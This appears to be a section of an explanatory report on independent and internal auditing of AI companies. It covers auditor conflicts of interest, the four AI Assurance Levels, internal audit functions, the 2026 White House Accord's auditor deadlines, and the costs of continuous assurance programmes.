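An auditor who needs a client's business next year has a reason to be lenient this year. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much this matters in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. These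 auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone.

Brundage and colleagues propose similar protections for AI. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit, and standard terms would prevent companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. People who move between the industry and auditing would have to wait before working on matters involving their former employer or client. The paper also calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they assess, and for a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation.

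Formal independence isn't enough to make an evaluator's report trustworthy. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope, tests within it and issues a favourable report. If the evaluator also helped to design the controls, its objectivity is doubtful. If the major risks were outside the scope, customers may mistake a limited finding for a general endorsement. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and would benefit from stricter rules that exclude cheaper competitors.

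A low price can also be a warning sign. In *Boardroom*, an article for the Institute of Internal Auditors' magazine, Kelly (2026) urges boards to question the reliability of "audit mills" that sell cheap and easy SOC reports. The bank's board could ask how many hours the auditor spent on the software firm and how many tests failed. A report with no exceptions may mean that the firm is excellent or that the auditor did very little.

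### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues call their four levels of assurance AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level leaves the reader with less to take on trust:

| Level | What the auditors do | What the reader must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company gives them | The company's information, and everything about the company outside that system |
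| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | Any remaining statements that the auditors could not check |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and assess the full range of relevant systems and processes | That the company has not skilfully deceived the auditors |
| AAL-4 | Do enough to rule out deception that would change the conclusion | The auditors' own competence and honesty |

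The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for companies that build such models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced among them. Most outside assessments fall short of even AAL-1 because they use only public information and products that anyone can buy. When companies grant deeper access, they usually negotiate a separate contract whose terms outsiders rarely see, and they can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that carry out assessments, and so stand to benefit from more assessments being done.

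The levels are a useful test of the bank's dashboard, although their designers had much larger companies in mind. If the software firm assesses itself, its "conformant" status doesn't reach any level, because no outsider took part. If an auditor reads the firm's measurements and agrees with them, that is AAL-1 at best. A reviewer who recomputes results from raw letters and plants secret faults relies much less on the firm's statements. But the bank will never reach the higher levels on questions about the model provider's premises. Its board should know which green lights on the dashboard depend on that provider, since nobody has visited it.

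### Internal audit

Large organisations already have internal auditors who check their colleagues' claims. They examine governance, risk management and controls, and report directly to the board. The bank's internal auditors don't work for the manager who runs the complaints department. They can see complaints, employees' corrections and past alarms without negotiating for access, but they can enter the software firm only if the contract allows it.

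Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that assurance at leading AI companies covers the organisation as a whole. Companies mostly buy outside tests of particular model capabilities and security certificates. The paper compares three things that internal auditors could examine:

| Subject of the audit | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
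|---|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour | Fast | High | High |
| The systems around it, such as logging and access controls | At a medium rate | Medium | Medium |
| Governance, such as who can stop a release | Slowly | Low | Low |

The ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they suggest that the cheapest audits, which also stay valid the longest, reveal the least about what the AI does. An organisation that wants a clean report at a low price will be tempted to audit its committees instead of its model.

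Lack of skill makes this more tempting. APRA found that many internal audit teams at large Australian financial firms couldn't properly assess AI. Loupe (2026), in *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit*, reports that 90% of internal audit functions now use AI and 77% include assessments of AI in their audit plans. A team can use a chatbot to write its reports, and schedule an audit of a chatbot, without knowing how to test one, so these figures are consistent with APRA's finding. Brown adds that an organisation without the skills for a single good assessment also can't design and run a monitoring programme to replace it.

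Gomez and colleagues suggest that a company can keep its own chief audit executive and bring in outside specialists. This would suit the bank because its own auditors know where the complaints come from and whom to ask about an ignored alarm, while a specialist could help them write 200 realistic leaks. Outsourcing everything would expose sensitive information to more people and leave nobody at the bank who understands the results, although it would look more independent.

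### The White House Accord

The largest current experiment in outside audits of AI companies began on September 29, 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding.

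Each company promises four layers of protection. It will have internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team that checks whether the controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will also check whether they work, and an independent board committee will receive everyone's reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems. At least on paper, the design addresses Brown's worry about unchecked monitors, because the outside auditor assesses the monitoring itself.

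The Accord doesn't specify how often the auditor must return, so a company could satisfy the auditor clause with a single assessment. In webindia123's detailed account of the text, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the only activity "on a regular basis" is the companies' meetings to update safety standards.

On December 3 the companies agreed on dates with the administration. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, gives them as follows:

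| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies must also hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards, so an auditor who starts at once may have no agreed criteria to audit against. The board committees are supposed to review compliance at the end of January. Even the least demanding audit that Brundage and colleagues describe takes several weeks to a few months and would probably be unfinished by then, so the committees will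 most likely be reviewing what the companies' own staff tell them.

The December statement also describes the job differently. It refers to hiring an external auditor "to monitor model safety", while the job in the September text is to assess whether the companies' controls and monitoring work. If the auditor runs some of the monitoring, somebody else will have to check it.

Desai objects that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible audit market would also protect auditors who do the work properly from those who undercut them. Both auditors have a commercial interest in such rules, but Desai's objection is sound, because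 the Accord as written would let a company hire a firm that had helped to build its controls.

AI companies disagree about what should follow a bad result. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's proposal for federal rules would not let the evaluator block a release, while Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. The Accord leaves the remedy to each company and its board committee.

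### What a continuous programme costs

There is little evidence on what continuous programmes cost, and most published figures cover only part of a programme. In Paul and Nandy's comparison, people spent 14 hours on the automated audit of a chatbot and 72 on the manual one. If every round took the same time, monthly automated audits would take 168 hours of staff time a year, more than twice as long as one manual audit, and quarterly audits would take 56. Later rounds may take less time if they find fewer failures, but these figures leave out the time people spend writing and updating the checks.

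Some of the cost goes to outside testers. Desai describes a new offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that includes quarterly technical tests. Desai also warns that if assurance becomes too expensive for small firms, it will leave gaps across the market. A firm with three products has far fewer customers over which to spread a specialist's salary than a large AI company does.

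Kim and colleagues say that many organisations lack the capacity or resources to design their own assurance process. They have published their interview questions, grading table and report template online for anyone to use, but an organisation that uses them still needs an experienced assessor. Small organisations are also the most likely to buy a cheap report from an audit mill, since the alternative may be no report at all.

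A small software firm can still do some of the most informative checks. At ten minutes each, writing 61 test complaints takes about ten hours, and the firm can reuse some of them. It could start by planting leaks and fraud complaints every quarter, comparing the number of letters sent with the number checked every month, and letting a customer pick the sample for recomputation. It would report far fewer indicators than a firm with 43 automated metrics, but the bank would know how often each one is wrong.
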